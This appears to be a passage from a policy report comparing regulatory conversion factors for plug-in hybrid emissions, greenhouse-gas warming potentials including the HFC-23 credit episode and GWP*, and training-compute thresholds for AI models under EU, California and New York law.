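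DOE (2026) recorded the return to the older rule in January. Iowa sued again on 4 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Challenges Amended Electric Vehicle Fuel Economy Rule* (2026). Later that month, DOE removed the fuel content factor, revised the equivalency factor again and invited comments in its *Petroleum-Equivalent Fuel Economy Calculation*.

### The utility factor for plug-in hybrids

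A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the grid. Its official emissions depend on the *utility factor*, the share of driving that the regulator assumes people do on the battery. If a car emits 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery, a utility factor of 84 per cent gives it an official value of 27 grams per kilometre, while a factor of 27 per cent gives it 124 grams.

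In *Smoke screen*, a report for the campaign group Transport & Environment, Navas Gohlke and Gimbert (2025) analysed readings from the on-board fuel meters of more than 800,000 plug-in hybrids registered in the EU from 2021 to 2023. They found that the official test assumed 84 per cent electric driving on average, while the cars drove only 27 per cent of their distance on electricity alone.

These figures measure slightly different things. The utility factor is the share of distance driven in *charge-depleting mode*, when the car mainly uses its battery but may also run its engine. On the road this share was 41 per cent, so people charged their cars about half as much as the test assumed. The engine also ran more than expected in this mode, with cars emitting 68 grams per kilometre on the road compared with an estimated 8 grams in the test.

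The EU has scheduled two corrections. The first lowered the utility factor for new types of car in 2025 and for existing models in 2026, and the second is due in 2027 and 2028. For a plug-in hybrid with an electric range of 70 kilometres, which emits 8 grams in charge-depleting mode and 170 grams otherwise, they work out as follows:

| | Share in charge-depleting mode | CO2 per km |
|---|---|---|
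| Original factor | about 80% | 40 g |
| After the first correction | 54% | 83 g |
| After the second correction | 34% | 115 g |
| Average road behaviour, 2021–23 | 41% | 128 g |

The last row uses the measured 68 grams for charge-depleting mode. The second correction assumes less battery driving than the meters record, which partly offsets the test's low emissions figure for that mode. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert estimate that road emissions would be almost twice the official values with only the first correction, and still 18 per cent above them after the second.

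### Longer range without lower emissions

The original factor rose with a car's electric range, so manufacturers could lower official emissions by fitting bigger batteries. Average range was 25 per cent higher in cars registered in 2023 than in those registered in 2021, and official emissions were 26 per cent lower, but emissions on the road were 5 per cent higher.

electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* gives a similar trend, with the gap between road and official emissions growing from 265 per cent in 2021 to 400 per cent in 2023. At Mercedes it grew from 329 to 614 per cent. The two studies use the same fuel meters, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The size of the gap is also less certain than its direction. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert find road emissions 4.9 times the official value in 2023, but about 4 times when they weight the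 models by actual sales.

The ICCT estimates that the gap averaged 99 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Over an assumed lifetime of 240,000 kilometres, that is about 24 tonnes per car, and 100 million tonnes for all the plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2025.

Plug-in hybrids still emitted 135 grams per kilometre on the road, 19 per cent less than conventional cars. The summary of *Smoke screen* calls the two roughly equal, which understates the difference, especially as plug-in hybrids tend to be larger and heavier than average. But according to the official figures, the reduction should have been 75 per cent.

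An optimistic utility factor also increases the distortion from super-credits. If the electric car in the first example were a plug-in hybrid rated at 27 grams but emitting 124 on the road, the official average would be 110.7 grams, or about 103 with the super-credits of 2020. Counting the hybrid at 124 grams and the petrol cars at their official values would give an average of 120.4. The average with super-credits is more than 17 grams lower, even though the hybrid emits more on the road than the petrol cars' official values.

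### The manufacturers' objections

The German industry association VDA wants the corrections reversed and wants carmakers to be allowed to sell plug-in hybrids after 2035. Peter Mock of the ICCT reports that carmakers also claim customers now drive a larger share of their distance on electricity, which he disputes. The data for 2021 to 2023 do not support the claim, but they cannot show whether it is true for newer models with much longer ranges and faster charging.

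A better objection is that manufacturers can't make their customers plug in. Many plug-in hybrids are company cars, and a driver whose employer pays for petrol but not for electricity at home has little reason to charge. Lower utility factors raise the official emissions of a well-designed car because of how other people use theirs.

But manufacturers do control how often the engine has to help the battery. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert find that cars whose electric motor is about 90 per cent as powerful as the engine emit 45 grams per kilometre in charge-depleting mode, while cars whose motor is about half as powerful as the engine emit 105. They recommend regular corrections based on road data, made separately for each manufacturer, so that a company with stronger motors would benefit. Companies that sell mostly to business fleets would probably still do badly.

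The corrections affect how many fully electric cars manufacturers need to sell. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert estimate that if the EU cancelled the corrections, the required share would fall from 58 to 45 per cent of sales, and to 32 per cent for companies that focus on plug-in hybrids. The estimates come from a group that wants to keep the corrections, but cancelling them would lower the required share in any case, because plug-in hybrids would be counted as emitting less. This counts against the argument that generous treatment of plug-in hybrids prepares the market for electric cars, since each plug-in hybrid sold lets a company sell fewer fully electric cars.

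### American rules in late 2026

The United States no longer limits greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles. On 12 February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed every vehicle standard based on it, back to the 2012 model year. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the repeal also ended the related credits, averaging and trading, but left the fuel economy standards in place. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, health and environmental groups sued in February, and a coalition led by state attorneys general sued in March. Both cases were before the D.C. Circuit in mid-2026.

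The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has weakened the fuel economy standards it sets. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) covers model years 2022 to 2031, including several whose cars are already on the road. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) gives the expected average for 2031 as 34.9 mpg, down from 49.3 mpg under the previous standards. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) puts the earlier goal at 50.4 mpg.

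Part of the reduction comes from how NHTSA treats electric cars and credits. NHTSA's proposal, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), left out electric cars, the electric driving of plug-in hybrids, compliance credits and off-cycle adjustments when calculating what manufacturers could achieve. The agency says the law requires this. But manufacturers can still count electric cars in their fleet averages. If a tenth of a company's cars are electric and count as 116 mpg each, the rest need to average only 32.4 mpg for the fleet to reach 34.9. Leaving a technology out of the target but counting it towards compliance has much the same effect as a credit.

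The final rule ends trading between manufacturers for credits earned from the 2028 model year onward. Manufacturers can still trade credits earned earlier and use them for up to five years. Ending trading would normally make a standard more expensive to meet, but the fine for missing it is now zero, so few companies have much reason to buy credits.

From the 2030 model year, the rule also moves many SUVs, crossovers and minivans from the light truck category to the car category. This partly addresses the long-standing problem of passenger vehicles qualifying as trucks, though under much weaker standards.

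AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 30 November 2026. It also gives government estimates that the rule will cut compliance costs by about $1,289 per vehicle and add more than $1,600 in fuel costs over the vehicle's life. A coalition led by California has sued, as have environmental and consumer groups.

### The European revision

EU law still requires new cars to emit 55 per cent less CO2 than the 2021 baseline by 2030 and no CO2 from 2035. According to ICCT's *European Parliament approves weakening of 2025 climate target for carmakers*, the European Parliament approved a change in May 2025 that lets manufacturers meet the 2025 target on average over 2025 to 2027.

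In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 CO2 reduction target to 90 per cent and bringing back super-credits for small electric cars made in the EU (European Parliament, *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*). The Commission's reasons, quoted in a parliamentary draft from May (European Parliament, 2026), are affordability and the competitiveness of European industry. These may be good reasons to support small cars, but they differ from the older argument for super-credits. An imported electric car of the same size would emit just as little on the road but earn no extra credit.

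Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 on 4 November 2026 to go further. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* reports that the committee's version lowers the 2035 reduction target to 87.5 per cent. Small EU-made electric cars would count as 1.4 vehicles and certain highly efficient ones as 1.2, with another 0.1 for cars in social leasing schemes. Manufacturers would also have to offset part of their remaining emissions with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU, which reduce emissions from steelmaking rather than from driving.

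An 87.5 per cent cut from the 2021 baseline of 110.1 grams leaves an average of 13.8 grams. A company could reach that if half its cars were plug-in hybrids rated at 27 grams and the rest were electric. Primary Ignition's *MEPs on Environment Committee vote 48 to 30 to cut EU 2035* (2026) cites a similar projection from Transport & Environment, in which half of sales could be range-extender cars, which are plug-in hybrids whose engine mainly extends the battery's range. Le Journal de l'Automobile's *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (2026) cites a simulation in which fully electric cars make up only 68 per cent of sales in 2035.

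The result depends heavily on the utility factor. In a separate text, three parliamentary committees voted to keep the current calculation for EU-made plug-in hybrids until the end of 2029 and then update it every year from road data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. This would block the second correction for these cars, so the official value for the car with a 70 kilometre range would stay at 83 grams instead of rising to 115. If such cars made up 9 per cent of a company's sales, the EU-wide share of plug-in hybrids in 2025, its average would be about 3 grams lower, worth about €280 per car at the EU's penalty rate. From 2030, the yearly updates could prevent a repeat of 2021 to 2023, when official emissions fell but road emissions did not.

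France and Germany had agreed on their own compromise on 15 October, which kept the Commission's 90 per cent and had no steel credits. None of these changes is law yet. The full Parliament expects to vote on both texts in December 2026, before it negotiates with the member states.

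## CO2-equivalence and the weighting of greenhouse gases

A rule that covers several greenhouse gases has to add them up, and a tonne of methane warms the planet much more than a tonne of carbon dioxide. Regulators therefore multiply the tonnes of each gas by a conversion factor and call the result tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The usual factor is the *global warming potential* (GWP):

GWP = warming effect of 1 kg of the gas, summed over a chosen number of years ÷ warming effect of 1 kg of CO2, summed over the same years

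The warming effect here is *radiative forcing*, the extra heat that the gas keeps in the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes the values for 20, 100 and 500 years in *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021). Most climate policy uses the 100-year values.

### Methane over 20 and 100 years

Methane stays in the air for about 12 years on average, while about two fifths of a kilogram of CO2 is still there after a century. One way to compare them is in kilogram-years, where a kilogram that stays in the air for one year counts as one. Kilogram for kilogram, methane in the air has roughly 120 times the warming effect of CO2, including its effects on ozone and water vapour. A simplified calculation then gives nearly the same values as the IPCC's:

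| | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of methane, in kilogram-years | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| 1 kg of CO2, in kilogram-years | 14.2 | 52.4 |
| Methane divided by CO2 | 0.68 | 0.225 |
| Multiplied by 120 | 81 | 27 |

Methane does most of its warming in the first 20 years, while CO2 goes on trapping heat, so methane's weight relative to CO2 falls as the period gets longer. The IPCC's 500-year value for methane is only about 8.

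The choice of period can reverse a decision. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either 10 tonnes of methane or 500 tonnes of CO2. The methane counts as about 280 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years, which favours preventing the CO2, but as about 810 tonnes over 20 years, which favours preventing the methane. Similarly, if 3 per cent of a gas power station's fuel leaks before it reaches the station, the leak adds about 30 per cent to the station's CO2-equivalent emissions using the 100-year factor and 90 per cent using the 20-year one.

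Physics determines how much heat each gas traps in each year, but not how many years should count. A 20-year period ignores the warming that today's CO2 will cause for people born later. A 100-year period gives year 99 the same weight as year 1 and gives year 101 no weight. In 1990 the IPCC offered 20, 100 and 500 years as options for discussion and attached no special significance to any of them.

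The period matters much less for long-lived gases. HFC-23, an industrial gas that lasts for more than two centuries, has a GWP of 12,400 over 20 years and 14,600 over 100.

### Other choices inside the formula

The formula also sums heat over the whole period instead of measuring the temperature at the end of it. Another metric, the global temperature potential, compares how much warmer each gas makes the planet in one chosen year. Most of methane's effect has faded after 100 years, and in 2013 the IPCC put its 100-year value at only 4.

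Scientists must also decide which indirect effects to include. Warming from any gas causes land and oceans to absorb less CO2. Earlier GWPs included this response for CO2 but not for other gases, which understated the other gases' warming effect relative to CO2. The IPCC's 2021 report includes it for all gases by default, according to an IPCC presentation.

The same presentation gives two 100-year values for methane, 29.8 for fossil methane and 27.0 for other methane. Each kilogram of methane eventually turns into about 2.75 kilograms of CO2, which accounts for nearly all the difference. The carbon in methane from a cow came from the air recently, so the resulting CO2 adds nothing new. An official who has already counted the carbon in leaked natural gas should also use 27.0, to avoid counting it twice. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* notes that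 the IPCC spread its methane values across three sections of two working groups' reports, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one.

### How treaties and laws handle revisions

The IPCC has revised the factors in most of its major reports:

| IPCC report | Methane, 20 years | Methane, 100 years | HFC-23, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63 | 21 | none |
| 1995 | 56 | 21 | 11,700 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | 12,000 |
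| 2007 | 72 | 25 | 14,800 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 | 12,400 |
| 2021 | 81 | 27.9 | 14,600 |

Three decades of research raised methane's 100-year value by about a third. Using a 20-year horizon instead would have roughly tripled the value in any of these reports.

A new IPCC value has no legal effect until governments adopt it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped developed countries' emissions, used the 1995 values. Under its Article 5, a revision applies only to commitment periods agreed after the revision, so the caps for 2008 to 2012 kept a methane factor of 21 even though the IPCC had moved to 25. The second period, from 2013 to 2020, used the 2007 values. Reporting rules under the Paris Agreement use the IPCC's 2013 100-year values until countries agree on later ones, and allow countries to report other metrics as a supplement.

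This delay keeps targets stable. Suppose a country emits 80 million tonnes of CO2 and 1 million tonnes of methane in its base year. Its total is 101 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent with a methane factor of 21, and 108 million with a factor of 28. If officials applied the new factor only to later years, unchanged emissions would look like a 7 per cent increase. Recalculating the base year solves that problem but still changes how much a methane cut reduces the total. Halving methane emissions would cut the total by 10.4 per cent with the old factor and by 13 per cent with the new one.

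Revising a gas's weighting factor can make more sites subject to national reporting laws. In January 2025 EPA raised the methane factor in its greenhouse gas reporting programme from 25 to 28. Many sites had to report only if they emitted at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. A site emitting 950 tonnes of methane a year went from 23,750 to 26,600 tonnes of CO2-equivalent and crossed the threshold, although its emissions had not changed. Legislators can also choose a different period for comparing the gases' warming effects, as New York did when it wrote the 20-year values into its climate law in 2019.

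### A by-product worth more than the product

The most expensive problem with CO2-equivalence involved HFC-23, a gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent they prevented, and developed countries bought the credits to help meet their caps. The treaty required the reductions to be "additional", meaning they would not have happened without the scheme.

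Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, worked out what this meant for a factory that produced 3 kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 of refrigerant:

| For each kilogram of HCFC-22 | |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 0.03 kg |
| CO2-equivalent at a factor of 11,700 | 351 kg |
| Value of the credits at €10 each | €3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | €0.09 |
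| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | €1.60 |

The credits were worth more than twice as much as the refrigerant, and would have been worth more at any credit price above about €4.60. Destroying the HFC-23 byproduct cost only about 25 cents per tonne of CO2-equivalent. By 2008 the scheme covered nearly all HCFC-22 production at existing plants in the developing world. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that 19 projects had received 288 million credits, about half of all credits issued up to then.

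The perverse incentive came from paying for reductions below a baseline that the factory could influence, not from too high a factor. The IPCC later raised the factor, and a factor of 14,800 would have increased the credits by a quarter. The credit scheme paid the factory €117 for each kilogram of HFC-23 it made and then destroyed. A tax of €10 per tonne, using the same factor, would have charged the factory €117 for each kilogram it released, so making less of the gas would have saved money.

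### Evidence that factories adjusted their output

Officials foresaw the problem and excluded new factories. They also set two limits for existing ones, which the CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”* describes. A factory could earn credits only on its output of the refrigerant HCFC-22 up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate used to calculate credits, HFC-23 as a share of HCFC-22, was capped at 3 per cent or the factory's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower.

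Wara suspected that some factories had inflated these baselines. Output at participating plants grew by 50 per cent over the baseline years he examined, while analysts had predicted 33 per cent for the industry. The average reported waste rate was 2.99 per cent, almost exactly the maximum, though DuPont had achieved 1.3 per cent in the United States. Wara calls this evidence circumstantial, because demand for refrigerant was also rising and older factories may have been less efficient.

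Data from after the projects began are more convincing. The campaign group CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports. Waste rates had varied a lot before the scheme, but most factories now held them at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut or stopped production until the first day of the next crediting year. The Meth Panel, the expert group that advised the CDM's board, found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached the limit.

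Two factories also produced HFC-23 at a lower rate during periods when they had used up their allowance and could earn no credits. One averaged 1.1 per cent over five months, though its lowest rate in the baseline years was 1.64 per cent. Its refrigerant output was in the normal range, so a change in production volume doesn't explain the drop. For a factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, the difference between those rates is 54 tonnes of HFC-23, or credits worth about €6.3 million at €10 each.

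Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, likewise found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods without credits, and concluded that CDM rules largely determined refrigerant output. Like CDM Watch, he used data from the registered projects, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent. Two factories are a small sample, but they kept running while their incentives changed, which makes them better evidence than a comparison between different plants.

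The total effect on emissions is harder to judge. Some factories destroyed more HFC-23 than they could claim credits for, and the Meth Panel thought that at least some of this extra destruction would not have happened without the scheme. Those uncounted reductions could offset much of the excess credit. But the scheme still gave factories an incentive to produce waste, and it was expensive. Wara cites an estimate of $31 million a year for destroying all the developing world's HFC-23, while the projects expected about 82 million credits a year, worth over €800 million at €10 each.

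### The rule changes and the European ban

China responded to the windfall by taxing revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 per cent. By Wara's figures, a factory then kept about €1.23 per kilogram of refrigerant, before the cost of destroying the HFC-23. This was less than the refrigerant's price but still a large subsidy.

The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010. CDM Watch wanted a maximum waste rate of 0.2 per cent. At a credit price of €10, this would have reduced the credits to 23 cents per kilogram of refrigerant, still enough to cover the nine-cent cost of destruction. The Meth Panel proposed 1 or 1.4 per cent, according to CDM Watch (2011), and the CDM Executive Board later considered 1 or 1.2 per cent (*Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001*). A campaigners' press release, PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas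 industry to continue*, reports that the final decision cut the credits by two thirds but did not affect projects until their current crediting periods ended.

The European Union, the main buyer, went further. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned HFC-23 credits from the EU's emissions trading system starting 1 January 2013, with a grace period until 30 April for companies covering their 2012 emissions. It also banned credits for destroying nitrous oxide at factories that make adipic acid, a nylon ingredient. The European Commission argued that the high returns on HFC-23 credits encouraged factories to produce as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed. HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, and European governments were already paying to phase it out under a separate treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

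In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) doubts that a better baseline could have solved the problem. In his model, a developer decides whether to build a polluting plant, and then the board decides whether to pay to clean it up. Once the plant is running, the board would rather pay than see the gas released. The developer expects this and builds a plant that would not otherwise have been worth building. Even a board that knows the true baseline therefore cannot credibly threaten to refuse credits.

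The board's refusal to credit new factories is partial evidence against this. But, as Calel's model implies, the refusal left those factories free to release their HFC-23. Europe was better placed to commit itself because, as a buyer, it could write a ban into law. Calel and Wara both favour considering a fund that pays for destruction directly, which could cover the nine-cent cost without paying €3.51.

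### Counting the change in methane emissions

The dispute over *GWP\** (pronounced "GWP star") concerns the conversion factor itself. If a herd of cattle emits the same amount of methane every year, new methane roughly replaces what breaks down, so the amount in the air and the warming it causes stay nearly level. CO2 from a power station that runs steadily for decades accumulates, and so does the warming it causes. Under the ordinary GWP, both sources count as a constant number of tonnes of CO2-equivalent each year.

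Myles Allen and colleagues proposed GWP\* in 2016 and set out the method formally in 2018. It treats a lasting rise in methane emissions like a one-off release of CO2:

CO2-equivalent per year = GWP × 100 × (change in annual methane emissions over 20 years ÷ 20)

Under GWP\*, with a 100-year GWP of 28, each extra tonne of annual methane emissions counts as 140 tonnes of CO2 a year for 20 years, or 2,800 tonnes in total. After that it counts as zero unless emissions change again. A country that emits a steady million tonnes of methane a year therefore emits 28 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year under the ordinary GWP and zero under GWP\*. If its methane emissions fall by a tenth over 20 years, its total under GWP\* is minus 14 million tonnes a year during that period.

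The physical case for GWP\* is strong because cumulative emissions under it follow global temperature closely. The ordinary factor overstates the added warming from a steady source and understates it from a new one. Later versions of GWP\* also count a small part of each year's emissions, because the climate is still responding to past methane.

Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, accept the case for global totals but object to using GWP\* for individual countries. Their figures for methane in 2015, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person, include:

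| | Ordinary 100-year GWP | GWP\* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Australians emitted four times as much methane per person as people in China, but GWP\* gives Australia a credit and China a debt because Australia's emissions had fallen from a high level while China's had risen from a low one. Rogelj and Schleussner call this *grandfathering* because it treats a country's past emissions as its entitlement. They calculate that if New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, it would gain an allowance of about two and a half times its annual CO2 emissions.

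They also test alternatives that compare each country's emissions with an equal share per person or with zero. With zero as the reference, New Zealand's figure rises to about 41 tonnes per person (8.3 × 100 ÷ 20). This number is no more neutral, since, as Rogelj and Schleussner point out, using one year instead of 20 in the formula would make it 20 times as large.

Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021) responded to the paper in *Comment on ‘unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, and Rogelj and Schleussner (2021) rebutted the response in *Reply to Comment on*. One defence of GWP\*, which follows from its arithmetic, is that the grandfathering comes from starting the count recently. If the calculation starts before a country had any methane emissions, it includes every past increase and so the country's whole contribution. The defence is a good one for measuring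 responsibility, but governments setting targets for 2035 or 2050 nearly always start from a recent year. GWP\* describes how a change in emissions affects the temperature, which doesn't settle how much each country ought to cut.

The dispute has reached national policy, though no country has replaced the ordinary factor in its UN reporting. In October 2025 New Zealand's government announced that it would lower its 2050 target for cutting methane from farming and waste from 24–47 per cent below 2017 levels to 14–24 per cent. An official review panel had linked the lower range to keeping the warming caused by methane at its 2017 level. In Rogelj and Schleussner's climate model, methane emissions must fall by about 10 per cent every 20 years to do this, or 16 per cent over the 33 years from 2017 to 2050, so the range is physically plausible.

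The target counts tonnes of methane, so it doesn't need GWP\* or any other conversion factor. But it shares the reasoning behind GWP\*, that a country has done enough once its methane adds no further warming. Ireland's official climate advisers used a similar idea, "temperature neutrality", when they proposed carbon budgets for the 2030s in December 2024. Critics object that methane is one of the few gases whose reduction can lower temperatures within decades, and that countries with large herds could continue to cause most of the warming they cause now.

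### Why the 100-year factor has survived

A company can apply the ordinary GWP by multiplying this year's emissions by a factor. GWP\* also requires emissions figures from 20 years ago, which many companies lack and which are hard to assign when one farm buys another. CO2 makes up about three quarters of the world's emissions in CO2-equivalent, so a questionable factor for methane does not affect most of the total.

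Dividing the work between scientists and governments has also helped. The IPCC calculates the values but does not recommend a metric, and governments decide which period to use and when to update. Unlike the utility factor for plug-in hybrids, a GWP doesn't depend on officials' assumptions about how drivers behave, which can prove wrong. Effective compute would also need someone to calculate the factor and someone to decide when it becomes law.

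Reopening the choice of metric would be difficult. Countries have written their targets, emissions records and credit contracts in 100-year terms, and Rogelj and Schleussner warn that a new metric can change the meaning of an existing target without anyone openly deciding to do so. Every government can also work out whether it would gain or lose, as the figures for Australia and China show, and UN climate decisions normally require consensus. Updating methane's 100-year factor from 21 to 25 and then to 28 was much easier, partly because under Kyoto the new values never applied to a target already in force. A UN workshop reviewed the metrics used since the first IPCC report, according to UNFCCC (2023), but countries have kept the 100-year factor for their official totals.

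## Raw FLOP and effective compute as legal triggers

Training FLOP can be added up without a conversion factor because each operation counts equally, whereas adding methane to carbon dioxide requires one. A regulator needs a factor for FLOP only if the total is meant to reflect what the model can do. The EU, California and New York all use the unadjusted total.

### How to count training FLOP

A language model learns from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives the usual rule:

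training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold.

The rule assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. The correct estimate counts only the parameters in use, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 15.5 trillion training tokens. Counting all the parameters would give about 9 × 10²⁵.

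The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' rated speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The two methods can give different results. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at half their rated speed. By the rule of six, the model would have needed 108 trillion tokens to reach that figure, three times as many as any other model in the examples. The chips probably ran more slowly than the Commission assumed or did other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

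The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. It has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

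A developer that contests the presumption must supply the evidence and meet its obligations in the meantime. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

The guidelines ask developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but with several exceptions:

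| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a "teacher" model for distillation |
| | Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning |
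| | Research that only teaches the staff something |

The exception for teachers could matter a great deal. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student on the teacher's outputs. If the teacher has a trillion parameters and generates a trillion tokens of private training data, at two operations per parameter per token, generating the data adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's counted total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the teacher. The Commission can still designate the student as a model with systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the model.

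A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without becoming responsible for it.

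The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April 2026, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had called for one and tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* describes plans to brief national governments on a change.

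### California and New York

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold and applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above it. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

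Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A smaller company is exempt from these additional duties even if it finances a very large training run.

California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law has no detailed rules on synthetic data, distillation or reward models, so two developers could count the same project differently. It also defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, which seems to exclude a small company that fine-tunes another company's very large model.

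Only the Legislature can change California's threshold, though National Law Review notes that the state's Department of Technology must review it every year.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including its treatment of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The threshold is part of the statute, so changing it would ordinarily require another act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a separate test for models distilled from a frontier model, which covered them if the computing cost more than $5 million. That test addressed the student model in the European example more directly than a FLOP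 count can.

### What the raw count misses

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues in a 2025 article written with staff at Google DeepMind that a change in how developers train models is a larger problem for a fixed threshold than better algorithms. If better algorithms only made the main training run more efficient, legislators could compensate by updating the threshold from time to time. The main training run once accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training computation, but developers now get much of a model's ability from other stages, and a FLOP used in one stage can add far more ability than a FLOP used in another.

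Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reward it for solving them, which teaches it to reason at length. Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that Epoch believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used in GPT-4o's main training run. It also thinks that using the same amount of computation to extend the ordinary training would have made almost no difference.

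The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because o1 also uses more computation on each answer. But either the European or the American rules would have counted at most about 10 per cent more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from a very large main training run. GPT-5, released that August, was stronger, but Epoch judged that it had probably used less training compute in total because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Ranking models by FLOP can therefore place a weaker model above a stronger one, even within one company, and a threshold between these two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and Epoch expected the decline to be temporary, since developers would soon scale up reinforcement learning too.

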